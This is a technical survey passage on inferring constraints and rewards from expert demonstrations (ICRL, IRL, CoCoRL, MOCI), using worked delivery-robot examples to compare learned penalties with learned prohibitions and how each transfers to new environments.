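Without the bonus, a large enough penalty always works in any one environment with finitely many states and actions, if some policy avoids every violation. The constrained problem is then a linear program, and standard duality gives a finite multiplier. At any penalty above that multiplier, every policy that risks a violation scores worse than the best policy that doesn't. The penalty needed may be enormous when actions have random results.

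With the bonus, no finite penalty works if the banned action is available in a state the agent can reach. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the best policy in this case:

π(a | s) = exp(q(s, a)/w) / Σₐ′ exp(q(s, a′)/w)

Here q(s, a) is the expected total, including the bonus, from taking action a and then acting as well as possible, and w is the weight of the bonus. An exponential is never zero, so every action has some probability. A penalty can therefore make a crossing as rare as the designer likes but can't eliminate it.

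This is also why their result on replacing constraints with penalties (Proposition 3.4) doesn't cover hard constraints. Their proofs use a version of Slater's condition that requires a permitted policy to spend some time on every combination of state and action. When the budget is zero, no permitted policy spends any time in the garden, so the condition fails.

For engineering purposes, a large enough penalty is nearly equivalent to a ban. If crossing brings a gain of 1 and the entropy bonus has weight 1, a penalty of 14.8 reduces crossings to one in a million, and 21.7 reduces them to one in a billion. A perfect optimiser would leave identical records under a ban and a large enough penalty. The entropy bonus makes the two distinguishable in principle, through the assumption that experts occasionally cross when the penalty is finite but never when crossing is banned.

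### A cap that looks like a weaker preference

Quotas can be confused with preferences in a different way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the example of an expert who repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. With an entropy bonus of weight 1 and no constraint, the expert would take the better action 88% of the time. A constraint caps that action at 75% of choices, and the expert takes it exactly that often.

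An IRL learner that doesn't account for the cap interprets its effect as a weaker preference. The expert picks one action three times as often as the other, so the learner infers a reward difference of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, when the true difference is 2.

An ICRL learner knows that the difference is 2, so it can work out that something takes off about 0.9. But that something could be a cap of 75% or a price of 0.9 on the better action. The two produce the same choices in the same proportions, so no amount of further data from this situation can separate them. They come apart only if the rewards change:

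| Difference in reward | Better action chosen under a cap of 75% | Better action chosen at a price of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 89% |

When the difference falls to 1, the cap no longer affects the expert, who would choose the better action no more than 75% of the time anyway, but the penalty still applies. A smaller difference can therefore be as informative as a larger one, which isn't true for a hard ban.

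### All the rewards that fit

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Theorem 4.5 describes every reward that would lead a constrained expert to behave in a given way. When the regulariser f has a well-defined slope ∇f at the expert's occupancy measure μ, a reward r fits the behaviour if and only if it has the form

r = ∇f(μ) + u + Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ − e

The first term, ∇f(μ), is a reward that would explain the behaviour without a constraint. In the example with the cap, this reward differs by 1.1 between the two actions.

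The second term, u, is potential shaping, a way of changing rewards that never changes behaviour. It assigns a number η(s) to each state, adds η(s) to the reward for leaving the state, and subtracts γη(s) from the reward for arriving there. Suppose η is 5 in the garden and 0 everywhere else, with a discount factor of 0.99. The robot loses 4.95 points when it enters the garden and gains 5 when it leaves one step later. Discounting the gain by one step reduces it to 4.95, so it cancels the loss.

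This can mislead anyone who inspects a learned reward for signs of a norm. A penalty of 4.95 at the garden gate looks like a rule against trespassing, but a reward on the way out cancels it, so the robot crosses as often as before. Without active constraints, maximum causal entropy IRL recovers the expert's reward only up to such shaping, so an inspector has to look at the reward for a whole trip instead of the penalty at one spot.

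The third term sums over every active constraint, meaning one whose limit the behaviour exactly reaches, and each λᵢ can be any number from zero upwards. The cap of 75% is active, so a learner that knows about the cap can add any amount to the better action's reward. Reward differences of 1.1, 2 and 200 all fit, because once the cap limits the expert, the records no longer show how strongly the expert prefers the better action.

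The last term, e, can lower the reward of any action the expert never takes, by any amount. It disappears under an entropy bonus, because the expert then takes every action sometimes. With other regularisers it remains, even when there are no constraints. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example that penalises the squares of the action probabilities. The expert in it always takes the better action, and any difference in reward of at least 1 explains this behaviour.

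The theorem concerns unknown rewards and known constraints, but it also has a consequence for ICRL. If the reward is known and the expert has an entropy bonus, the behaviour determines the product λc up to shaping, but not λ and c separately or whether they come from a budget. In a single environment, an ICRL learner that observes a soft constraint therefore learns a penalty and has to assume that the penalty comes from a limit.

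### When the reward is unknown too

If the learner knows neither the reward nor the constraint, the possibilities multiply. Here are a few that fit a perfect optimiser who always takes the pavement:

- The garden route is worth 10, the pavement is worth 9, and gardens are forbidden. This expert would cross if someone lifted the ban.
- The garden route is worth 8, the pavement is worth 9, and nothing is forbidden. This expert has no wish to cross.
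- Both routes are worth 0, and gardens are forbidden. This expert obeys the rule and doesn't care about speed.

All three of these experts make the same deliveries, but only the first and third have a norm about gardens. Nearly all ICRL methods avoid this ambiguity by taking the reward as given. In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav and colleagues also learn only a single constraint. They write that learning more than that would require a way to prefer some combinations of rewards and constraints over others.

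Supplying the reward leaves the problem to the designer, who must decide in advance what counts as the task and what counts as a norm. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) makes this criticism of ICRL and of Safe RLHF, which learns a reward and a constraint from people's comparisons of behaviour. Safe RLHF doesn't need to know the reward, but people must give a separate kind of label for each objective. Another approach is to observe experts who have different goals but the same constraints, as *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) do.

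### Misread rewards

The designer can also get the reward wrong. Suppose no rule forbids crossing the garden, and the route is worth only 7 to the expert because mud clogs the wheels, but the designer has entered it as 10. An expert with β = 1 will cross on about 12% of trips, and has a 28% chance of making ten trips without crossing. The learner, using the designer's reward, predicts that an unconstrained expert would cross on 73% of trips, so it calculates that ten trips without crossing favour a ban by about 500,000 to 1. With the right reward, the ratio would be 3.6 to 1.

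More data may make the error worse. If the mud is so bad that the garden route is really worth 2, there is a 91% chance that all of a hundred trips will be clean, and the learner's odds in favour of a ban will then reach about 10⁵⁷ to 1. A Bayesian learner's confidence doesn't guard against this error, because the learner assumes the nominal reward is correct.

The opposite mistake is to use a reward that already includes a penalty for breaking the unknown constraint, which hides a real norm. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) states that the known reward must not contain such a penalty. If a designer had estimated the value of each route from drivers' choices, the garden might get a value of 8, below the pavement's 9, because drivers respect the ban. Crossing the garden would then offer no extra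 reward, so the learner would have no evidence that a rule keeps drivers out.

### Mistakes and habits that look like norms

The paper on positive-unlabeled learning also assumes that each demonstration earns at least a share 1 − δ of the best permitted reward. In the two-route example, the conclusion depends on δ. With δ = 0.05, an expert allowed to cross the garden for 10 would have to earn at least 9.5, so taking the pavement for 9 shows that the garden is forbidden. With δ = 0.1, the expert needs only 9, and the same trip doesn't show whether the garden is forbidden. Setting δ too low therefore risks mistaking carelessness for a norm, and setting it too high risks missing real norms.

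In the maximum-entropy model, β plays a similar role, but it affects two comparisons a learner might make in opposite ways. The table shows how strongly ten clean trips favour a ban when crossing would gain 1.

| Assumed β | Ban against no rule and no penalty | Ban against a penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (careless) | 1,700 to 1 | 170 to 1 |
| 1 | 500,000 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10 (careful) | 10⁴³ to 1 | 1.0 to 1 |

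A learner that overestimates how carefully the expert acts will be too sure that something keeps the expert out of the garden. Underestimating the expert's care makes the learner too sure that the reason is a ban rather than a dislike, so neither a high nor a low estimate guards against both errors.

A single β also can't describe people's most consistent mistakes. The model treats errors as independent from trip to trip, so a long run of identical choices looks deliberate. Suppose the two sides of a street are equally good and the expert always drives on the left out of habit. The model predicts an even split and gives ten left-hand trips in a row a probability of 1 in 1,024, so those trips are 1,024 times as likely if the right-hand side is banned. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would add that ban, since it removes half of the predicted trips. An expert who has never noticed a shortcut would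 mislead the algorithm in the same way.

The feasible cost set partly avoids this problem. Its formal definition puts no extra cost on an untaken action that would have earned no more, so the right-hand side remains allowed. (In an informal sketch of the idea, however, Yue, Li and Liu say that an equally good path the expert never takes must break a constraint, which would treat the habit as a ban.) The formal definition does not help with the unnoticed shortcut, because the shortcut would have earned more. Gaurav and colleagues expect their own method to fail similarly. They hypothesise that if the demonstrations are suboptimal, the method will learn some other constraint that makes them optimal.

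A constraint can also be misread as a preference. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. They find that different kinds of error lead to meaningfully different inferred rewards and performance. If the garden gate was locked every time the expert went past, an IRL learner that assumes it was open will infer that the expert dislikes gardens. The robot may then take the long way round even after the owner unlocks the gate.

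## What can be learned when the expert's own goals are unknown?

When the designer doesn't know what an expert wants, watching several experts with different goals helps. A driver who always avoids gardens may be obeying a rule or may dislike gardens. If a dozen drivers with different customers, vehicles and ideas of a good route all avoid gardens, a rule becomes the more likely explanation, because tastes usually vary more than rules do.

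Suppose there is a 10% chance that a town bans driving through gardens. Each driver independently has a 30% chance of disliking gardens enough never to drive through one, even without a ban. Seeing one driver stay out raises the probability of a ban from 10% to 27%. Seeing three drivers stay out raises it to 80%, and seeing five raises it to 98%. Seeing more trips by the same driver leaves it at 27%, because a driver with that strong a dislike would stay out on every trip anyway.

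Demonstrations with different goals also give evidence about different rules. The expert had no reason to use the muddy underpass, so avoiding it was almost no evidence of a ban. A detour by a driver whose customers live at the far end would be much stronger evidence.

### One constraint for many tasks

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, vary the goals but still assume that the learner knows the reward for each task. In their example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. They describe the learning problem as a game between a policy π, a multiplier λ and a constraint c. For one task, the game is

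max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π of [ J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc) ]

Here J(π, r) is the expected total of r under policy π, and π_E is the expert's policy. The policy tries to do at least as well as the expert on reward minus penalties. The constraint tries to widen the gap between them, which it does by putting costs on whatever the learner does and the expert doesn't. The algorithm plays the game as follows:

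1. Find the policy with the highest reward whose expected cost under the current constraint is no higher than the expert's. An inner loop adjusts λ to hold the policy to that limit.
2. Choose a new constraint that makes all the policies found so far look as costly as possible compared with the expert. An extra term stops the constraint from swinging back and forth.
3. Repeat for a set number of rounds, then pick the best constraint using data kept aside for the purpose.

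The alternation resembles the method of Gaurav and colleagues, but here the designer doesn't have to supply a budget, because the expert's own cost serves as the budget.

Kim and colleagues prove that, if the true constraint is among the candidates, at least one round produces a constraint under which the trained policy earns at least as much as the expert and exceeds the expert's true cost by at most ε̄T. T is the number of steps in a trip, and ε̄ is how much worse, per step, the sequence of constraints did than the best single constraint would have done. With 200 steps and an ε̄ of 0.001, the excess is at most 0.2, and this limit shrinks towards zero with more rounds. The expert doesn't have to be optimal, but the guarantee covers only behaviour on the task, so the learned constraint may still forbid far too much.

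With a single task, the constraint that fits best is likely to be too strict. As with maximum likelihood, it can forbid every place the expert didn't visit. The multi-task game therefore adds up the gaps from all the tasks and looks for one constraint that fits them all, with a separate λ for each task. For example, if the demonstrations include one driver going to the north of town and another going to the south, the learner can't forbid the streets that only one of them uses.

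The main experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with ten tasks, one for each cell in the right-hand column. The robot could walk through walls, but each step inside one had a cost of 1, and the learner didn't know where the walls were. The published maps divide the maze into 100 cells, 64 of them open. All the learned maps include every real wall, but most add false ones.

| Demonstrations used | Open cells wrongly marked as wall |
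|---|---|
| One task | 15 |
| Ten tasks learned separately, then averaged | 16 |
| Ten tasks learned separately, keeping every wall found | 33 |
| Ten tasks learned together | 0 |

The false walls learned from the single task cover seven of the ten goals. Combining ten separately learned constraints doesn't help, because each could forbid areas that the other nine experts used. The perfect score slightly overstates the result, since the network gives graded scores and the researchers chose the cut-off that turns them into walls, but the difference between learning separately and learning together is still large.

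Kim and colleagues also tried single tasks with very simple constraints, such as a speed limit of 0.75. When they restricted the learner to a linear function of speed, it found the right limit. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the learned constraint was no longer exact, but the resulting policy was as safe as the expert and earned more reward.

They also give a condition under which the demonstrations identify the true constraint, but it is hard to meet. It requires as many different expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, which is 648 for a 9-by-9 grid with eight moves. Each policy must be exactly at the constraint's limit, and none can be a mixture of the others. Each must also take every action in every state at least occasionally, which experts who obey a hard constraint never do. Kim and colleagues consider this too demanding and instead prove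 a weaker result about average performance on new tasks.

### Why a shared penalty can fail

A company could more simply give each driver a personal reward and apply one shared penalty to all of them. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* proves that this can fail even when the personal rewards are known.

Suppose a rule limits deliveries on each side of a street to half the total, so every driver has to split trips evenly. One driver earns 1 point on either side. Another earns nothing on the left and 1 point on the right. An even split is optimal only if both sides are worth the same after the penalty. The penalty must therefore be equal on both sides for the first driver but 1 point larger on the right for the second, so no shared penalty works for both. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling the same constraint by a different multiplier for each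 task, which can be 0 for the first driver and 1 for the second.

### Mixtures of safe behaviour are safe

The same paper proposes CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), which learns constraints from several demonstrated policies, all of them safe, and a list of features that the constraints might depend on. It can be used without knowing the rewards, the budgets or the number of constraints.

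CoCoRL describes each policy by its feature totals, the expected discounted sum of each feature over a trip. It assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of features, so the expected cost of a policy is the same weighted sum of its totals. Write f(π) for the totals, φ for the unknown weights and b for the unknown budget. If policies π₁ and π₂ both stay within the budget, then for any share w between 0 and 1,

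φ · ( w f(π₁) + (1 − w) f(π₂) ) ≤ w b + (1 − w) b = b

A mixture of safe policies is therefore safe whatever φ and b are, even with several constraints. The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the demonstrations. With two features, each demonstration is a point, and the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

Suppose a company records how many minutes per shift its drivers spend on lawns and how many they spend making noise after dark. (Discounting doesn't matter here.)

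| Driver | Minutes on lawns | Minutes of noise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 6 |

The hull is a triangle, and a policy is inside it if lawn minutes divided by 4 plus noise minutes divided by 6 is at most 1. A robot with 1 minute on lawns and 3 of noise scores 0.75, so it is certainly safe. A robot with 3 minutes of each scores 1.25 and falls outside. It would still be safe if the town has separate limits of 4 minutes on lawns and 6 of noise, but not if the town has one combined limit that matches the triangle. The three drivers' demonstrations are consistent with either rule. The paper proves that the hull is the largest set of policies that can be guaranteed safe from safe demonstrations alone.

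The robot can lose reward by being this cautious. If it earns 2 points per lawn minute and 1 per noise minute, its best policy within the triangle is to copy driver B, which earns 8 points. If the demonstrations also include driver D, who wants both and spends 4 minutes on lawns and 6 making noise, the triangle becomes a rectangle and the robot can earn 14. The paper proves that this loss goes to zero as demonstrations accumulate if the experts' rewards are weighted sums of the features and the experts are optimal, or nearly optimal in a way that resembles the maximum-entropy model.

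If the experts are optimal, their demonstrations also show what is forbidden. Driver D preferred 4 minutes on lawns and 6 minutes of noise to what the other three drivers did, so D must value both and would have liked 5 and 7 minutes even more. Since D didn't choose that, it must be forbidden. Whether 5 minutes on lawns with no noise is allowed remains uncertain, and the paper suggests using such uncertain cases to decide which demonstrations to request next.

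Without driver A, the hull shrinks to the line between B and C, and even a robot that makes no noise and keeps off lawns is no longer certified as safe. CoCoRL has no built-in assumption that less noise is better, so the company also has to include some quiet drivers in the demonstrations.

CoCoRL can also accept the wrong behaviour when a norm depends on something other than totals. On the shared street, the robot that tosses a coin before each journey has the same average totals as an equal mix of two drivers, each following one of the two acceptable patterns, so CoCoRL would accept it. The proof is correct, but it covers only costs that add up step by step.

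### CoCoRL at a junction

The driving tests used a simulated four-way junction. Each artificial driver had the goal of turning left, turning right or going straight, with its own preferences about speed and heading. All had the same four limits. They could exceed the speed limit on at most 20% of steps, drive too close to another car on at most 20%, be off the road on at most 10%, and be in a collision on at most 5%.

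Across five runs, every policy CoCoRL found inside its hull kept to the true limits. With about 200 demonstrations, these policies also earned high rewards. With fewer, the search sometimes found no policy in the hull, and the car fell back on standing still before the junction, which is safe but earns no reward. In one test, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns, and the car still learned to go straight safely.

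The IRL methods in the comparison earned decent rewards but were often unsafe. Crashes also reduced the reward, and the methods usually avoided them, but they ignored the speed limit and the required gap to other cars, where obeying meant giving up reward. In separate tests on 10-by-10 grids, with 100 runs per setting, none of the IRL methods learned safe policies, not even the one that was given the experts' rewards.

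Two details weaken the driving result. The researchers gave CoCoRL only four features, one for each of the four limits, so it didn't have to work out which features mattered. They say the method would work with all nine features but would need more demonstrations, and more varied ones. Also, a learner that stored every demonstrated policy and replayed the best one did better than CoCoRL on familiar tasks, though the researchers made this easy by giving it perfect copies. Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL itself is limited to mixtures of past behaviour and may do very badly on a new task. Unlike their method, though, CoCoRL doesn't require the experts' rewards.

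### Splitting one expert's reward

Variety isn't available if there is only one expert. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, learn a single reward by IRL and split it into a task part and a constraint part:

r = r_task + r_constraint

The designer specifies only a family that the task reward must belong to, such as rewards based on distance to the goal. The method looks for the member of that family whose policy is closest to the expert's behaviour, measured by KL divergence. The rest of the learned reward becomes the constraint part. For a new task, the designer supplies a new task reward, and the robot must keep the penalty at each step no higher than the highest penalty at any step in the demonstrations.

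In their main test, Jang and colleagues had a simulated robot carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. They trained the method on 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, then tested it in 6,000 environments with three kinds of object. It reached the goal without a violation in up to 89.1% of trials. With new objects, it outperformed the next best method, by Anwar and colleagues, by up to 72%. A real robot arm then learned from 16 demonstrations with a bar and carried a T-shaped object without large tilts.

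These results are encouraging, partly because the competing methods needed the task reward and this one didn't. But the tray is a favourable case because the goal concerns position and the constraint concerns tilt. In the driving example, avoiding gardens conflicts directly with speed. If speed favours the garden route by 1 point and the rule subtracts 2, the driver prefers the pavement by 1 overall. When the designer allows any weight on speed from zero upwards, a driver who doesn't care about speed matches this behaviour more closely than one who does. The method would then infer a penalty of 1 instead of 2. It would also treat any preference outside the task family as part of the constraint. For example, if the expert liked to hold the tray low, the robot would learn to prefer that too.

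A 2019 method by Park, Noseworthy and colleagues infers simple local goals and constraints together. As Jang and colleagues describe it, the constraints keep each feature within the range observed in the demonstrations. For example, if the expert never tilts the tray more than 8 degrees, the robot is not allowed to tilt it 10 degrees, even if the true limit is 15. When Jang and colleagues tested this rule on the tray task, its success rate fell sharply with new objects.

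### A pile of unlabelled trips

A company's records may not even show which kind of driver made each trip. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, from May 2026, presents a method for this case called MOCI. The designer states only how many types of expert there are. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. For each trip, estimate the probability that each type of expert made it.
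2. Adjust each type's reward by maximum-entropy IRL, giving more weight to the trips that probably belong to that type.
3. Add bans one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry do, but judge each by how well it helps explain the whole pile of trips.

The paper tests MOCI on a 6-by-6 grid with two types of expert, one that likes grass and one that likes rocks. Neither may enter water. The method learned both preferences and the ban on water from ten trips by each type, shuffled together. It also banned several ordinary cells that neither type had visited.

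On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI's mean squared error in recovering the constraint was 0.027, against 0.25 for the maximum-likelihood method of McPherson, Stocking and Sastry and 0.36 for that of Anwar and colleagues. The paper's own check suggests that this advantage doesn't come from separating the expert types. Over 50 sets of demonstrations, a version of MOCI that assumed only one type had an error of 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two types, and the results varied between sets by far more than this difference. The two-type version was also barely better at predicting the trips. The grid may have been too small for the difference in goals to matter much, but the experiment doesn't yet show that sorting experts by their goals helps a learner find the constraint.

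### Arranging the variety

The company can also create variety by choosing where its drivers go, as in the active learning method of Qiu and colleagues. The method starts at the most uncertain point on the boundary and moves slightly into the suspected obstacle. It then searches for a start and a goal that lie outside the obstacle, on a flat surface through that spot, so that the expert has to bend around the obstacle to get from one to the other. This works where the obstacle bulges outwards. Where its edge curves inwards, the method places the start and goal along a line perpendicular to the edge. Because the obstacle's shape isn't known in advance, the method requests a demonstration of each kind.

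When the destination is chosen for the expert, the learner knows what the expert is trying to reach but not what else the expert cares about. Qiu and colleagues assume that the expert keeps the path as short and smooth as possible. If the expert also dislikes mud, they will detour around it even if the company sends them to fifty well-chosen addresses. The company would need to send different people to learn whether the mud is off limits or this expert just dislikes it.

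### When the constraint isn't shared

In all the multi-expert experiments above, every expert had the same true constraint. No experiment covers experts with different norms, but we can tell what to expect from how the algorithms work.

Suppose drivers B and C work for different firms, and each perfectly obeys their own firm's rules. B's firm allows 4 minutes on lawns but no noise, while C's allows 6 minutes of noise but no time on lawns. CoCoRL treats an equal mixture of their behavior, with 2 minutes on lawns and 3 minutes of noise, as safe, although it breaks both firms' rules.

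The other methods can't learn a norm that isn't universal. MOCI can ban only places that no expert entered, and the multi-task algorithm of Kim and colleagues considers only constraints that every expert satisfies. If nine drivers keep out of gardens and a tenth doesn't, neither method can learn a flat ban on gardens. The robot will follow only the rules that everyone accepts, so it will ignore those of a minority, such as a household that wants no deliveries on its day of rest. Sorting the experts into groups and learning a constraint for each wouldn't fully solve this, because a rule that only one group follows can't be distinguished from that group's preferences.

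An expert who breaks a shared rule affects the learned constraints in the same way as one who never had the rule. CoCoRL is especially vulnerable because the outermost demonstrations determine the hull. Suppose the limit on lawns is 4 minutes and one driver in 200 spends 12. An equal mix of that driver and driver C gives 6 minutes on lawns and 3 of noise, which CoCoRL then certifies as safe. To keep the hull simple, CoCoRL repeatedly adds the demonstration furthest from those already included, so it tends to pick the worst offender early. The CoCoRL paper lists the assumption that all demonstrations are safe as a main limitation. In the method of Jang and colleagues, one bad step in the demonstrations raises the limit for every later task. Kim and colleagues tested noisy experts, but their tests don't show what happens when an expert ignores a rule, because the noisy experts were clumsy and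 a person who ignores a rule does so consistently.

A shared taste causes the opposite error. The calculation at the start assumed that each driver's dislike of gardens was independent of the others'. Suppose instead that if there is no ban, there is a 5% chance that everyone in town dislikes driving through gardens, perhaps because the soil there is always wet. Then the probability of a ban can't rise above about 69%, however many drivers the company watches. Watching drivers with more varied goals won't raise that limit if they all dislike wet soil. The company would need to watch drivers who don't mind it, or ask someone who knows whether the drivers avoid gardens because of a rule or to keep their wheels clean.

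## Does a learned prohibition carry over to new situations better than a learned penalty?

In the earlier example of two delivery routes, a robot with a penalty for crossing gardens may start crossing them when the pavement route loses value, while a robot with a prohibition still goes round. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the garden route is worth 10 and the pavement route 9. A penalty of 1 + h, where h is a small positive amount, lowers the garden route to 9 − h, so the robot takes the pavement. In a new town, the garden route is still worth 9 − h after the penalty, but the pavement is worth only 9 − 2h, so the robot with the penalty drives through the garden.

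If h is 0.1, the pavement route only has to fall from 9 to 8.8 points for this to happen. But the example depends on a small penalty. The expert's trips fit a penalty of 50 just as well, and a robot with that penalty would keep to the pavement until the route was worth less than −40. The size of the learned penalty therefore depends mostly on the learning method. A method that keeps corrections small stops near 1. A maximum-likelihood method that assumes an imperfect expert keeps raising the penalty until it reaches some limit in the software, because each increase makes a record without crossings slightly more probable.

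A learned prohibition carries over badly if the expert wasn't following one. Suppose the expert only loses 2 points for each garden crossing. If the pavement route falls to 5 points, the expert would cross the garden for a net 8. A robot that had learned a ban would take the pavement and give up 3 points. The survey's example therefore favours prohibitions only because it assumes the expert was following one.

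### Folding the multiplier into the cost

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ordinary IRL can do the work of ICRL. They start from the game of Kim and colleagues, in which a constraint c, a multiplier λ and a policy π all change during training. Their Theorem 4.1 removes the multiplier, which leaves

max over c, min over π of [ J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c) ]

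As before, J(π, r) is the expected total of r under policy π, and π_E is the expert's policy.

The theorem requires the candidate cost functions to form a convex cone. The proof uses the fact that multiplying any candidate by a non-negative number gives another candidate. Fixing λ at 1 turns the original game into the simpler one, so the original game's value is at least as high as the simpler game's. Every product λc is also a candidate in the simpler game, so the simpler game's value is at least as high as the original's, and the two values are equal.

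In the two-route example, a garden cost of 1 with a multiplier of 3.2 gives the same penalty as a garden cost of 3.2 without a multiplier. The classifier of Anwar and colleagues can't produce a penalty of 3.2 without the multiplier, because its scores lie between 0 and 1.

The second half of the theorem connects this game to IRL, assuming that rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features, with any weights, positive or negative. Any solution to an IRL game with the known reward subtracted then also solves the ICRL game. However, a negative cost is a bonus, which a constraint can't express, so in practice Hugessen and colleagues push the learned costs towards positive values. They acknowledge that a convex cone violates a condition behind the guarantees of Kim and colleagues, but argue that large neural networks often fall outside those guarantees anyway.

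The theorem covers a single environment with a known reward, so it doesn't imply that a penalty learned on one street will work on another.

### Five simulated robots

Hugessen and colleagues tested the simpler approach on the five robot tasks from the benchmark by Liu, Luo and colleagues. They did five training runs (seeds) per task, each lasting 5 million steps, and compared two versions of IRL with the benchmark's implementations of Anwar and colleagues' method and the adversarial method.

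The basic version clips the learned cost to between 0 and 20. The fuller version replaces the clipping with a term that pulls the cost towards zero in places the expert visited and lets it grow elsewhere. It also estimates future reward and future cost with separate networks, and periodically resets the last layer of the cost network so that it can adapt as the learned cost changes.

The basic version violated the constraints less often than the method of Anwar and colleagues, and the difference was statistically significant on three of the four summary statistics. The fuller version did as well on violations and also earned significantly more reward before the first violation. Most of the gain over the basic version came from the new term on the cost. These are totals over all five tasks, and the results varied considerably between tasks. On two of the five robots, the confidence intervals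 for the old and new methods overlapped on both measures.

Another test used half-cheetah demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert's trajectories broke the constraint. Earlier work had found that Anwar and colleagues' method handled such data much better than IRL. Hugessen and colleagues' fuller version earned more reward than that method at all three levels, though the difference was significant only at 20%. Both methods kept violations near zero, while the adversarial method earned no reward before its first violation.

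The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the multiplier, because the new method also trains its policies with soft actor-critic instead of proximal policy optimisation. Hugessen and colleagues tried the older method with soft actor-critic, but it performed poorly. They conclude only that some versions of IRL can compete with ICRL, and they note that their results vary a lot between runs. They always tested the robot in the same environment where it had learned.

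### How many samples each approach needs

Yue and colleagues treat the simplified method as a form of IRC, which learns a correction to the known reward. They compare it with ICRL on how much data each needs and how well the results transfer to new situations.

For both, the learner may pick any state and action, see where the action leads, and see what the expert would do in that state. Yue and colleagues derive how many such samples are enough to estimate the whole set of solutions that fit the expert to within ε. Leaving out logarithmic terms, the limits are

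4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) for reward corrections

γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) for cost functions

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor, and R is the largest reward per step. The quantity σ grows as the smallest nonzero difference in reward between an action and the expert's behaviour shrinks. The second limit has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99 and about 11 when γ is 0.7. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference between the limits to the ICRL learner's extra task of working out which actions would have earned more reward than the expert's, because only those need a cost.

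Both formulas are upper bounds on the number of samples needed. Fewer might be enough, so a sharper proof might narrow or close the gap between them. The accuracy ε also refers to an error in reward points in one formula and an error in cost in the other. In the experiments, IRC settled sooner in the environment where it was trained, which supports the direction of the result but not the factor.

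### Which actions stay forbidden

Lemma 5.2 supports prohibitions in the case of hard constraints, where the cost budget is zero. It concerns actions that would earn more reward than the expert's choices in both the old and new environments. Any cost function that fits the expert's behavior assigns these actions a positive cost. Because the budget is zero, they are banned no matter how much reward they would earn in the new environment.

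The lemma protects only against temptations that the expert also faced, so it doesn't cover a new road that makes the muddy underpass attractive.

The short proof also assumes that the cost falls on the tempting action itself, but the definition of a fitting cost function allows it to fall on a later step. Suppose the learner puts a cost on being in the garden and none on turning into the lane that leads there. If the same turn in the new town leads to a playground that is also off limits, nothing the robot has learned rules out the turn.

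Theorem 5.3 gives conditions under which a reward correction fails. In the old environment, the correction makes the forbidden action worse than the expert's action by some margin. The robot will take the forbidden action in a new environment if the move raises that action's value, relative to every alternative, by more than the margin. The change can come from new rewards, new results of actions, or the new policy that follows from them.

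Yue and colleagues give an example on a grid two cells wide and five long, with a discount factor of 0.7. The goal is worth 10 and lies straight ahead of the start, with a forbidden cell halfway. The learner gives that cell a correction of −3. Just before the forbidden cell, going straight on is worth −3 + 0.7 × 7 = 1.9 and the detour is worth 2.4, so the robot takes the detour. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20, and moves in four of the cells have a 30% chance of going astray. Going straight on is worth 6.8 and the detour 4.0, so the robot drives through the forbidden cell.

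The failure can occur even without the randomness. In this grid, a correction of −3 stops working once the goal is worth more than about 12. A correction of −10 would fit the expert's demonstrations equally well and would keep working until the goal was worth about 40.

### Tests in new environments

The main experiments used four 7-by-7 grids, with three training runs for each method. Reaching the goal earned 1 point in the original grids and 2, 7, 7 and 15 points in the new ones, and the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%. Policies trained with the reward corrections entered forbidden cells in the new grids. With the learned cost functions, violations fell to zero and the reward approached the expert's.

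These tests put penalties at more of a disadvantage than it might seem. The goal is the only source of reward in the grids, so making it worth seven times as much is the same as measuring reward in smaller units. A designer who knew this could restore the correction's effect by multiplying it by seven. In the survey's example, the two routes change in value relative to each other, so converting units doesn't help. One defense of Yue and colleagues' test is that a robot can't distinguish a change of units from a real rise in the stakes, and a real rise is when people most want a rule to hold.

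They also trained a half-cheetah robot to stay out of its forbidden zone, then increased all rewards by 10% and added random noise to what the robot senses. The correction learned by IRC no longer prevented violations, and the ICRL cost function did better. The result is suggestive, but it comes from one robot and three runs, and the noise could account for some of the violations. The comparison also used Hugessen and colleagues' basic version of IRC, not their stronger one.

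A learned cost function also loses its guarantee when the constraint is soft. In one of the four grids, however, it stayed safe with a small positive budget as Yue and colleagues raised the value of the goal in steps from 1 to 2. The reward correction stayed safe up to 1.4 but failed from 1.6 onward.

They then show that the learned cost function can fail when the results of actions change. Ignoring discounting, suppose that entering a certain cell has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8, so a route that always enters the cell is forbidden. A learned cost of 0.85 also exceeds the budget and explains the expert's behavior equally well. In the new environment, the move into the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The true expected cost is then 0.9, which is still over budget, but the expected learned cost is 0.765, so the robot takes the route.

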